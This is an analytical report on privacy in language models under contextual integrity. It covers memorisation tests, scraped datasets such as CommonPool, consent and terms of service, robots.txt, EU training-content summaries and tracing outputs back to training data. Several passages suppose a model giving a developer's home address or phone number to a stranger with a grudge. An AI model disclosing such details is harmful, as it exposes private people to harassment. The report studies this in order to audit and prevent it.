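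Because models are sensitive to wording, the researchers asked about each flow many times. For the open models, they used 11 versions of the question and three orders of the answers, for a total of 33 prompts. In the part of the study without expected ratings, they kept a flow only if a majority of the answers agreed. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini about each flow nine times. It consistently gave negative ratings to smart devices sharing information for advertising or storing it indefinitely, and it rated most flows of audio or video of a device's owner as unacceptable. Earlier surveys of people had found similar attitudes.

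For the expected ratings in the other part, they used the survey answers collected for ConfAIde, although they criticise this kind of substitute for norms in their audit. They acknowledge that such substitutes may not reflect norms. Most models differed from the survey on many flows, though two had an average delta close to zero.

A model can have an average delta near zero and still make large errors. In the experiment, the delta for each flow is the model's mean rating minus the survey's, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model rates giving the developer's home address to a stranger two points too high, and giving the email address to a bug reporter two points too low, its average delta is zero. Averaging the absolute errors would give two.

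It is also hard to infer a model's training data from its answers. The researchers use those answers as evidence about data that nobody outside the company can inspect. But companies train chatbots further on people's preferences, and the study suggests that this training affects the bias. A chatbot's bias against advertisers could come from the web or from the people who rated its answers.

Asking a model about a flow also doesn't reveal what the model will do. This is a serious limitation, because PrivacyLens found that models' answers to questions were a poor guide to their behaviour as agents. A model could rate the disclosure of the developer's address as completely unacceptable and still print it when a stranger asks. The method can show whether a model has absorbed a norm at all, which would help to explain a bad disclosure. According to privaci.info, researchers at a 2025 symposium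 on contextual integrity discussed how to audit models' norms in this way.

### What a joint test would have to record

A test that combined the two lines of work would start with a detail the model has memorised and vary who asks for it. The table shows what one record might contain for the developer's home address.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence of memorisation | The model completes the project page with the right address, and does much worse on similar pages it has never seen |
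| Source context and terms | Software development; posted so that people could get in touch about the project |
| Sender's capacity | A company that runs a service for looking people up |
| Recipient's role, and how the model could know it | Someone with a grudge, who says so in the prompt |
| Information type in the output | A private person's home address, in the model's own words |
| Norm, and the evidence for it | Contact details are for project business; most of the maintainers consulted agreed |
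| Right response | Withhold |
| Result | Stated in 3 of 50 attempts, across five wordings |

The first row matters because a model that doesn't give out an address may not have memorised it. Suppose a tester asks for 1,000 people's details in situations where the model should withhold them, and it gives out 20. The violation rate is 2%, but if the model has memorised only 100 people's details, it gave out a fifth of what it had memorised. A larger model might have memorised 500 and would give out 100 if it disclosed the same share. The benchmarks in use avoid this problem by putting the information in the prompt, and PII tests avoid it by not assessing whether the model should answer.

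The memorisation literature has its own "contextual" measure, in which context means the surrounding text. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), a string does not count as contextually memorised if a model trained on different data predicts it equally well. This measure would help with the first row of the table but not the second.

The tester also needs cases in which the model should answer. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) offers a workable design with four kinds of scenario, which vary by whether the situation calls for the information and whether the recipient has a legitimate role. Sharing is right only when both conditions hold, as they could when a user needs the developer's email address to report a security flaw. A marketing firm might join the same discussion without a legitimate role in it. The most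 interesting case is a person whose role is legitimate in a different situation, such as a fellow contributor who wants the address for a dispute over a parking space. A model that has learned only that contributors may have the address would wrongly share it.

Scoring both oversharing and unnecessary withholding keeps a test from rewarding a model for staying silent. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about contextual integrity before responding reduced its leakage rate on PrivacyLens from 29.0% to 19.7%, but its helpfulness score, which the leakage rate doesn't capture, also fell from 2.75 to 2.31 out of 3.

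Some flows will have no settled norm, and the people consulted will disagree about others. The record needs a way to mark both cases, because forcing every flow into "share" or "withhold" produces the kind of label that Tamber and colleagues found in existing benchmarks. When a model breaks a clear norm, the violation is still only prima facie, and someone has to apply the CI heuristic before calling it wrong.

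A joint test on real people would itself create a privacy problem. To check whether a model reveals a forum member's diagnosis, the tester has to read the diagnosis, becoming another recipient the member never had in mind. Researchers could instead write documents about invented people in realistic contexts and train an open model on them, as Szep and colleagues did with invented financial documents. They would then know the source of every detail and the terms on which it was shared. The results would apply only to that model, so a company that wanted to test its own chatbot would have to add such documents to the chatbot's training data.

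## Do publication or terms of service cancel the original norms?

A lab whose model gives out the developer's phone number can reply that the number was on the open web. If the model repeats something a user once typed into a chatbot, the lab can reply that the user agreed to the terms of service. If either reply works, the norms of the source context would no longer apply, and nobody would need to ask who received the detail or on what condition.

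### The argument that public text is free to use

Companies that scrape the web, copying it with automated programs, often defend themselves by saying that the data was public. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog attribute this defence to OpenAI, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and hiQ Labs, which scraped LinkedIn profiles and claimed that LinkedIn's users had no privacy interest in what they had published. Solove and Hartzog reject the defence, but it has considerable merit.

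The developer chose to put the number on a page anyone could open. The stranger in the chat was already a possible reader, so the model only repeats what they could have found. Search engines have copied such pages for decades, and most site owners are glad of it. Learning from the pages also resembles reading them. A programmer who reads thousands of project pages picks up how people write bug reports and may happen to remember a phone number, and nobody thinks the programmer needed permission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes scraping as "simply machine-automated web browsing", which records what a visitor could have noted down by hand. The rule is also easy to apply, because a crawler can detect whether a page opens without a password but not what the norms of software development are.

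Someone who thinks publication cancels the original norms can make the argument in Nissenbaum's terms. On this view, publishing on the open web is a flow whose recipient is "anyone" and whose transmission principle is "for any purpose", so no later use could violate its norms. This is the best version of the argument because it does not assume that privacy means secrecy.

### Privacy in public

Nissenbaum was writing about "the problem of privacy in public" by 1998, several years before she introduced contextual integrity. In her theory, norms about information govern every part of social life, including the street and the web. She would say that the defender has assumed a transmission principle without evidence. An open page shows who can receive the information, but not on what terms. Customers in a pharmacy can see what the person ahead of them is buying, but few people would conclude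 that the customers may keep a list. Nissenbaum makes the same point with her example of the shopper's trolley.

The word "public" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings, of which Solove and Hartzog separate three. It can describe how many people know something or could easily find it. It can be an official designation, as with public records. It can also simply mean "not private", but a company that calls data public in this sense has assumed the data isn't private, which is what it needed to prove. The developer's page is public in the first sense, but that alone does not settle whether any privacy norm applies to it.

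The comparison with search engines is weaker than it first appears, because search engines send visitors to the sites they copy. Solove and Hartzog argue that other kinds of scraping lack this reciprocal benefit. Site owners have also long been able to ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which many obey even though it has no legal or technical force. So the acceptance of search engines is evidence for a norm that allows copying on certain terms, not for one that allows all copying.

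*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) observes that people memorise private information all the time and protect it by judging what to say to whom. A programmer who remembered the developer's number would probably give it to somebody with a bug to report and refuse somebody with a grudge. We let people read freely partly because we count on this discretion. The comparison with reading therefore supports training a model on the number only if the model shows similar discretion, and current models do so unreliably. The comparison seems right for what a model learns about English or the usual form of a bug report, since nothing about the developer passes to anyone.

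### Court records at the counter and on the web

Court records are a harder case for Nissenbaum because they are officially public. Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant, and the tenant wins. For years the file stays in the courthouse, where anyone may ask to see it. Then the court puts its files online, and later a developer trains a model on them.

| Parameter | At the courthouse | On the court's website | In a chatbot's answer |
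|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The tenant, as a party to a case | The tenant, as a name in a searchable index | The tenant, as someone the user is curious about |
| Sender | The court clerk | The court | The chatbot's operator |
| Recipient | People with enough reason to make the trip | Anyone online, including firms that copy files in bulk | Whoever asks |
| Information type | The record of one lawsuit | The same record, beside the tenant's other cases | A fact about the tenant's past, perhaps without the outcome |
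| Transmission principle | On request, in person, one file at a time | At once, by name, from anywhere | On request, without the file |

The file is the same in the first two columns, but landlords who would never have travelled to the courthouse can now check every applicant, and some will reject the tenant merely for having been in a lawsuit.

The US Supreme Court recognised this kind of difference in 1989, in a case that Solove and Hartzog discuss. Reporters had asked for criminal histories that the FBI had compiled, and argued that nobody could have a privacy interest in records that were already public. The Court disagreed because it saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and a single computerised summary. The effort of searching had given people a protection that lawyers call practical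 obscurity, even though no rule restricted access to the files.

Courts still have good reason to put their files online, because open records let people check whether judges are fair, and a website serves that purpose better than a counter in one town. A researcher studying how a court treats tenants needs many files but rarely the names, while a landlord screening applicants mainly needs the names. The CI heuristic would favour putting the files online in a form that helps the researcher more than the landlord, whereas a rule that allows any use of public records would treat the two the same.

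### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues distinguish publicly accessible text from text intended for the public. They give the developer's page as an example of information that is public on the web but has a well-defined context. Other text reaches the web against somebody's wishes, through leaks, copied conversations, or doxing (posting a person's private details to expose them). People also make posts public by mistake. When someone corrects or deletes a page, a model that learned from the older version becomes an unintended archive of it.

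Even a careful person has little control over what others write. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's replies, which reveal the divorce, and deleting their whole conversation still leaves the one between Bob and Charlie. Brown and colleagues also found an Enron employee who had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. She did not work for Enron and had sent nothing herself. Information can remain private even when many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before they published anything.

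For these reasons, Brown and colleagues doubt that asking for consent would help much. Users cannot weigh risks that experts only partly understand, and everyone who shares a piece of information would have to agree. They conclude that developers should train language models on text "explicitly produced for public use". A user could then adapt the model to their own private data, as long as nobody else used the adapted version.

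It is unclear what this conclusion would permit. In their discussion, Brown and colleagues also accept text "intended (or allowed)" for public dissemination, a weaker condition. If public use means that the public may read the text, the developer's page qualifies and the phone number goes into the model. If it means any use at all, the page does not qualify, but neither does most other writing about identifiable people. Brown and colleagues cite Wikipedia as an example of fully public information, yet it contains biographies of living people who did not write them and may not want them.

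Somebody would also have to certify that the text was intended for public use. Authors know what they meant but cannot speak for the people they mention. Websites can attach a licence, but it usually covers the author's words, so it helps with copyright more than with privacy. A lab could feasibly sort text by type of source and keep, say, government reports, reference works and published books. Comma, one of the models that Barmina and colleagues tested, shows that developers can train a working model on openly licensed text. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that separating out text intended for public use remains difficult.

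A strict version of the rule would exclude most forums, personal blogs and comment threads, which contain much of the web's informal language and a great deal of first-hand practical advice. The loss would probably be worst for languages and communities with few published books. Some of it could be avoided by removing names, since a thread about repairing a washing machine can be useful without the writers' names.

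The rule also forbids more than contextual integrity does. Nissenbaum's theory does not forbid training that never leads to an inappropriate flow. A hospital could, for example, train a model on its own notes if only the treating doctors can use it and the norms of health care allow that. But the rule is too weak in another way, because a model can misuse text that its author intended for everyone. A newspaper's report of an arrest is meant for the public, but a chatbot may still break a norm by bringing it up twenty years later when an employer asks about a job applicant. The rule makes more sense as a precaution for models that cannot judge when to repeat something, because it limits what they can repeat. Chatbots were much worse at such judgements when Brown and colleagues wrote, and the case for so broad a precaution weakens as models improve.

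### Consent, information or context?

Philosophers and lawyers have offered other reasons for limiting the reuse of public data. Orrù's *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* starts by comparing public reactions to two similar services. The charity Samaritans released an app that alerted Twitter users when people they followed seemed suicidal, and withdrew it within days after widespread criticism. A similar service in New Zealand reportedly met with wide acceptance. Both relied on social media posts, so the availability of the posts cannot explain the difference. Orrù sorts the arguments in the literature into three kinds.

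| Argument | When reuse is wrong | Typical case | Orrù's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person has not agreed to the new use | Profiling people with AI from their posts | People cannot keep track of who reuses their data |
| Data versus information | Somebody extracts information that the person did not mean to convey | Measuring faces in ordinary portraits | It is unclear which information and which techniques count |
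| Contextual norms | Information moves to a context where the old norms do not hold | Training language models on web text | It relies heavily on existing norms |

The consent argument comes from the philosopher Thomas Ploug, who proposes a right not to be profiled by AI using public data. People could waive the right by consenting. Orrù objects that a company reusing old posts cannot know what the people who wrote them would have agreed to, and that one person's data can reveal a relative's risk of disease. She also finds the right too narrow because it covers only profiling by AI. It would not cover a chatbot reciting the phone number, for example, because that does not involve profiling the developer.

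For the second argument, Orrù draws on the legal scholar Marion Albers, who distinguishes data, the signs stored on some medium, from information, the meaning that people draw from them in a particular setting. Someone who posts a party photograph wants to show that they were there, not to offer the measurements of their face. Applied to language models, this argument explains much about inference but little about regeneration. The commuter who complained about a hook turn did not mean to reveal that they lived in Melbourne, which a model can infer from the complaint. But when the chatbot repeats the developer's phone number, it conveys the same information the developer intended to share.

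Orrù combines the second and third arguments. She treats a change of context as a warning that a privacy violation is likely. Whoever wants to reuse the data must then show that the new use fits the norms of the original context, and at that stage it helps to ask what new information the use would extract. She also wants legislators to be able to change the norms, so that the theory is not limited to existing ones.

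Orrù's warning sign is deliberately broad. Information often changes context without breaking any norm, as when a historian quotes an old letter, but she treats the change as a reason for extra care, which seems reasonable. Her proposal to shift the burden of proof matters more. Today the developer has to discover that a model has the number and then explain why that is wrong. Under Orrù's proposal, the lab would have to explain beforehand why project pages are suitable training data. It could not do this for billions of pages individually, but it could for kinds of pages, and it would need a different justification for patients' forums than for software documentation.

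### Is scraping a kind of surveillance?

Solove and Hartzog object to the copying itself, arguing that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every principle behind modern privacy law. Scrapers do not tell people what they are taking or ask permission, and they collect as much as they can, often before deciding what to use it for. A company that scrapes customer data from a website also escapes the duties to protect it that usually come with receiving the same data under a contract.

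Solove and Hartzog also describe scraping as surveillance, which the sociologist David Lyon defines as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. The definition fits Clearview well, since it collected billions of photographs so that its customers could identify the people in them, but it fits a lab that crawls software documentation less well. The lab's copying is systematic and routine, but it is not focused on the developer whose phone number is copied with the rest of the page. Solove and Hartzog could answer that the risk depends on what the lab ends up holding, whatever it was looking for. That is a fair point about risk, but it makes the lab's conduct look more like careless collection than surveillance.

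Solove and Hartzog would allow scraping that serves the public interest and restrict harmful or risky uses, rather than ban scraping altogether. Search engines depend on it, and so do journalists and researchers who investigate powerful companies. A ban would also favour the largest platforms, which could train on their own users' data while smaller competitors went without. If only some countries imposed a ban, models might learn mostly from data from the other countries. Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) is more critical, calling the web scraping behind generative AI unlawful and a mass invasion of privacy.

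### Models are not databases, but datasets are

A common reply is that critics misunderstand what a model is. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, an issue brief from ICLE, a US law and economics centre, argues that a model holds probabilities and has no records to retrieve. It adds that memorisation is rare, occurs mostly with repetitive or predictable text, and becomes a privacy problem only when a model discloses something. ICLE argues that rules treating a model as a store of personal data would burden a useful technology for little benefit.

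Much of this agrees with contextual integrity, which also examines whether information flows from one party to another. But ICLE makes memorisation sound rarer than its evidence shows. Its rate of about 0.1% for GPT-2 comes from dividing the memorised samples that Carlini and colleagues confirmed by all the samples they generated. They checked only a small fraction of those samples, so 0.1% is a minimum. ICLE also considers models unlikely to repeat details about private individuals unless those details appear many times across the web. This is generally true, but GPT-2 repeated the developer's details even though they appeared in only a few documents.

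ICLE explicitly sets aside whether companies may train on personal data. Its argument therefore does not rebut Solove and Hartzog's. However one classifies a model, its training dataset is an ordinary collection of records that people can search, copy and pass on.

### What an audit found in CommonPool

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited one such dataset, DataComp CommonPool, in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. The dataset contains 12.8 billion captioned images, which its makers took from Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022. They intended it for academic research on models that connect images and text. They distribute it as a table of captions and links, and each user runs a program that fetches the images from the original sites. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times.

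In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the total. They used software to read the text inside the images, then searched that text and the captions for keywords and anything that looked like personal information. The software produced many false positives, such as random digits flagged as account numbers, so the researchers inspected the flagged entries themselves before counting them.

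They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. They found children's birth certificates, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Another photograph's caption named a high school student who had attended a queer event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an article.

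The researchers studied job seekers' résumés most closely. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. They then searched for each person online and kept a document only if a public profile or news story matched it on at least three points, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. This left 168 documents. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, the whole should contain about 168,000 such documents (95% confidence interval: 136,000 to 200,000). The true number is probably higher, because the search missed many résumés and not everyone has a public profile.

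Many of the 168 documents included a home or work address, a date of birth or a photograph, and some mentioned a disability or a criminal record. A few contained details about other people, such as the job seeker's children or referees. About 80% of the 168 came from three image-hosting domains, so many of the copies in the dataset may not be ones the job seekers posted.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by having the download program blur faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring misses at least 100 million images of real faces, and any user can switch it off. More than a fifth of the links in the sample no longer worked. In about a fifth of those cases the website refused access, but anyone can still read the captions in the table.

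The audit does not show that any model repeats these details. It covered an image dataset, and its text searches were mostly limited to English. But it considerably weakens the argument from publication. These documents were all on the open web, where anyone could see them, yet it would be absurd to infer that the owner of a passport had released it for every use. In a more ordinary case, the writer of a résumé wants strangers to read it, but as possible employers.

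Nobody in the chain has to take responsibility, either. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B, a similar dataset, and asked for the records to be removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, because the dataset contained only links.

### Does clicking "I agree" create a transmission principle?

Conversations with a chatbot were never public, so a company that wants to train on them cannot appeal to publication. It relies instead on its terms of service, which can change after people have started using the product. In 2023, the video-call company Zoom quietly changed its privacy notice to say that users agreed to the use of their data for training AI, and backed down when people noticed. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies that applying such a change to data they already hold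 could break the law.

Nissenbaum lists consent among the transmission principles. Consent can satisfy a principle that a norm already contains, but it is less accurate to say, as a company might, that users create a new one by accepting its terms. When a patient signs a form, the clinic may send records to an insurer because health care has a norm under which a signature is enough for that. If the form also allowed the clinic to sell the records to advertisers, the signature would be just as real, but it would not show that health care has a norm allowing the sale.

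Suppose a user tells a chatbot about their sister's failing marriage. The user has accepted the terms of service, but the sister has not. If the norm requires consent from the person the information is about, that consent is missing. Now suppose the user describes their own symptoms, and the terms allow the company to use conversations to improve its service. The user has arguably agreed to training. But if a later model repeats the symptoms to a stranger, the information flows to a new recipient, and few people would read "improve our service" as permission for that.

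The same terms of service usually cover everything a person types, even though different norms apply to an illness and a school essay. Brown and colleagues mention the extreme case of Crisis Text Line, a helpline that admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. Even if the helpline's terms had allowed this, people in a crisis would struggle to study them, and better customer service does not serve a helpline's purpose. The practice would work against that purpose if it made people reluctant to text a counsellor.

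Agreement counts for more when a company asks about training separately, in plain language, and the chatbot works just as well for people who refuse. Orrù reports a similar proposal from mental health research, under which scientists would use only social media posts that people had explicitly donated. Such consent could support a new norm for chatbots. But a user still could not consent on the sister's behalf, and a user who changed their mind after training would find it hard to remove the information from the model.

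Solove and Hartzog note that OpenAI made deals in 2023 to obtain articles from the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer. Such a deal can settle a dispute over copying, but the people described in the articles are not parties to it. Terms of service can also count against a lab. Many websites' terms forbid scraping, which gives users some reason to expect that what they post will stay on the site.

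At the 2025 symposium on contextual integrity, according to PrivaCI's record, the researcher Bilgesu Sumer argued that people who post publicly do not expect companies to train AI on their posts, but that they are getting used to having their privacy violated. To "expect" something can mean to predict that it will happen or to believe that it ought to. Users may expect a chatbot company to keep and reuse whatever they type, while still believing that it should not. Surveys can try to separate the two meanings, and the distinction matters because Nissenbaum's norms concern what people are entitled to expect. If resignation were enough to change a norm, a company could change it without anyone's agreement by violating it until people got used to it.

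## Can a training document's original context be recorded and traced?

If publishing a phone number doesn't cancel the norms that applied to it, a lab that wants to respect those norms has to know what they were. It needs provenance, a record of where each document came from and on what terms people shared and collected it. To judge contextual integrity, the lab would need the record to include the five parameters of the original sharing and the purpose of the source context, since it has to weigh a new flow against that purpose under the CI heuristic. The table compares such a record for the developer's page with what a typical web dataset offers.

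| What the record should contain | For the developer's page | What a web dataset offers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer, as maintainer | Any name that appears in the text |
| Sender | The developer | The page's web address |
| Recipient | Users of the software, and other visitors | The fact that a crawler could open the page |
| Information type | Contact details for a project | The text itself |
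| Transmission principle | Offered so that people can get in touch about the software | Perhaps a licence |
| Purpose of the context | Making the software work | Nothing, unless somebody has labelled the site |

The web address and crawl date are more useful than the table suggests, because a person can use them to look up most of the other details. Anyone who opens the project page can see who runs the project and what the number is for. If the page has changed, an archive may have the old version. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, to recover monthly copies of websites' homepages, crawler rules and terms of service going back to 2016.

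Nobody can look up billions of pages this way, but a lab could label whole websites. Longpre and colleagues had people classify about 6,000 sites by purpose, such as news, online shopping or forums, and note whether users wrote most of the content. Knowing that a page comes from a patients' forum is more useful for judging contextual integrity than knowing its licence. A language model could label the remaining sites, although *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that a model may hallucinate when it fills in missing provenance.

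Keeping a complete record of every document's original context would itself create a privacy problem. A file listing which forum member told whom about which illness would be more useful to someone prying than the forum itself. Labeling whole sites mostly avoids this problem, but it gives every document on a site the same label.

### From the project page to the training text

Suppose the developer's page reaches the lab through Common Crawl. The crawler saves the page's code, its address and the time of the visit. It saves the developer's reason for posting the number only if the page includes it.

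A program then extracts the text. It discards the layout and often the menus, sidebars and footers, which would clutter the training data. If the number is in the main text and the note "for security problems only" is in a sidebar, the program keeps the number but loses its transmission principle.

Deduplication programs find identical or nearly identical pages and keep one copy. This makes memorisation less likely, but it can also change the apparent source. If a site that collects programmers' contact details has copied a project's entire page, the program may keep that copy instead of the original, and the record will then show the wrong context.

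Finally, filters remove text of poor quality. Longpre and colleagues studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three popular corpora made from Common Crawl, and note that their makers also filtered out personal details such as addresses. Filters for personal details can miss a phone number with unusual spacing. A filter that drops short lines could delete the sentence that explains what the number is for but keep the number.

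At best, the dataset keeps a document's web address and date with its text. But a training program normally passes only the text to the model, so the model learns the contents without learning where they came from.

Dataset documentation doesn't record each document's original context. A dataset card describes a collection as a whole, for example its languages and crawl dates, and cannot give the terms on which one maintainer posted one number. Many developers don't provide even a general description. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a review of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent document for models. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance research, attributes companies' secrecy to business goals and the fear of giving away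 knowledge.

Licences are also a poor substitute. The Data Provenance Initiative, the research group behind "Consent in Crisis", had earlier audited the licences of widely used datasets and found that the information was often ambiguous or missing. Even a complete licence can work against privacy, because many open-source licences require anyone who copies the software to keep the author's name with it, and complying can spread a developer's details further.

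### What site owners tell AI crawlers

For "Consent in Crisis", Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that supplied the three corpora. They recorded each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, the file of instructions for crawlers. They calculated how much of each corpus came from sites that completely blocked at least one AI developer or web archive.

Such sites accounted for about 1% of the tokens in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Restrictions in terms of service were much more common, covering roughly half of the tokens, though with wide margins of error. Longpre and colleagues observe that most crawlers ignore such terms.

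In the sample of C4's largest sites, site owners blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the tokens, Common Crawl's from 13.3% and Google Search's from only 1.0%. This supports the view that people accept copying for search engines on terms they don't extend to AI training.

The figures describe what owners wanted in 2024, but C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so a site that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 was usually objecting after its pages had been collected. The developer's page was also unlikely to carry any objection. In a random sample of sites, mostly run by organisations and individuals, only 3.4% had a restrictive robots.txt and 15.7% had restrictive terms. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the absence of a restriction as consent, which seems right for owners who had never heard of AI crawlers.

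The audit stops in April 2024, but later surveys suggest that the trend continued. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reports that 94% of 12 million websites had a robots.txt file with at least one instruction, though not necessarily one about AI. In the 8,419 valid files covered by Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), instructions to stay away outnumbered permissions for every AI crawler named, by 5 to 1 for OpenAI's GPTBot and 12 to 1 for Common Crawl's CCBot. Zyte, which sells scraping services, counted files instead of tokens, so its figures don't extend the earlier series.

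### Can robots.txt express a transmission principle?

A robots.txt rule states which parts of a website a named crawler may visit. For example, it can disallow GPTBot from the whole site. In Nissenbaum's terms, the rule specifies a recipient and either allows or disallows access. A developer who posts a phone number on the site cannot use robots.txt to make it available only to people with a bug to report.

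A crawler's name can partly indicate its purpose if a company runs a separate crawler for each purpose. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and ChatGPT-User to look up pages during a chat, so a site owner can refuse the first and admit the second. This doesn't work for Common Crawl, whose single crawler supplies both AI labs and academic researchers. Owners also have to keep track of the names. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not the crawler Anthropic uses.

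The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a more expressive vocabulary. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines terms that owners can use to state how automated systems may use their content. According to the blogger astral100, the draft had two categories in April 2026: training a foundation model, and search that sends users back to the source. An owner could allow search and refuse training in a single line.

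This is much closer to a transmission principle, because it attaches a condition about use to the content. The search category suits the developer fairly well, since a visitor who reaches the project page learns what the number is for. But the vocabulary was still a draft in September 2026. In July, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page listed a companion draft, on how to attach the preferences to web pages, as expired.

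Any such signal also comes from the site's owner. On the project page, the owner and the subject are the same person, but a member of a patients' forum cannot edit the forum's robots.txt, and the forum's owner may be willing to sell the posts. Crawlers can also ignore the signal. PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers* cites 2025 research that found crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter and some AI crawlers rarely checked the file. A refusal in robots.txt is therefore decent evidence that a site's owner considers training inappropriate, but the absence of one shows very little.

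### The EU's summaries of training content

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must include. Companies must name the large public datasets and their own crawlers they used, describe the kinds of website they crawled, and state whether they trained on users' conversations. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content, though small companies can list fewer.

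The Commission says that the summaries may help people exercise their data protection rights, but the template doesn't require companies to disclose individual pages. If the developer's page is on its own small site, the domain probably won't be in the top 10%. If it is on a large code-sharing platform, the platform will be on the list, but the developer can't learn anything about the page from that. If the lab obtained the page from Common Crawl, the lab only has to name and link to that dataset, because the list of domains covers only what a company crawled itself. The Commission recommends that companies answer questions about unlisted domains from people with a legitimate interest, but this is voluntary.

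Companies have been slow to provide even these summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries and a fifth document that resembled one, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. The fifth document was Microsoft's, for its Phi-4 model. Asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

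More summaries appeared as the EU's AI Office gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no company had listed the websites it crawled. Most companies named Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. Common Crawl publishes dated versions, so someone who knew the version could check whether it contained the developer's page and what the page said then.

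By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The group gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while two small models from the developer Pleias got A+ for both. The quality may improve, since the AI Office sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But even a perfect summary would give the developer only a list of datasets and domains, not the terms on which anyone shared a phone number.

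### Matching an answer to the training text

An investigator can also start from a model's answer and work backwards to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest model, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

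The search is fast because Liu and colleagues prepared an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. The system works through these steps:

1. It finds every passage in the answer that also occurs word for word in the training data, and keeps only the longest version of each. A passage cannot run past the end of a sentence or line.
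2. It multiplies together how frequent each token in a passage is, and keeps the passages with the lowest result. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The second step favors a phone number because its sequence of digits is improbable. If each digit makes up one in 200 tokens, ten digits have a probability of 0.005¹⁰, or about 10⁻²³, compared with 10⁻⁶ for three common words that each make up one in 100 tokens. The system would therefore highlight the developer's number and show documents that contain it. For most web documents, it also shows the original web address, which an investigator could use to reconstruct the source context.

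A match proves that the string is in the training data, but Liu and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the matching document caused the output. The model may have learned the string from another document, or produced a common phrase without having memorised it. A ten-digit number is unlikely to match by chance, so a match is good evidence that the model learned the number from somewhere in its training data.

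Failing to find a match proves less than finding one, because an exact search can miss even a small change. For example, it would not match "555-0143" on a page to "555 0143" in the model's output. Rewording causes more serious failures. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces of code but often failed to rank the true source of longer ones first after the variables were renamed. Each new name broke the match into fragments that many documents shared.

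### Estimating which document had the most influence

Influence methods try to identify which training documents caused a model's output, which matching alone can't establish. *TRAK*, one such method from 2023, was tested on fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that cause a model to state a given fact. Retraining the model without a document would be the surest test of that document's influence, but it takes far too much computation, so most methods use gradients to estimate the result.

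A gradient states, for every weight in the model, how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, training on the document made the answer more likely. The standard formula for the influence of document d on answer q is:

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(q) and ∇L(d) are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the document. H is a matrix that describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and in practice researchers approximate it.

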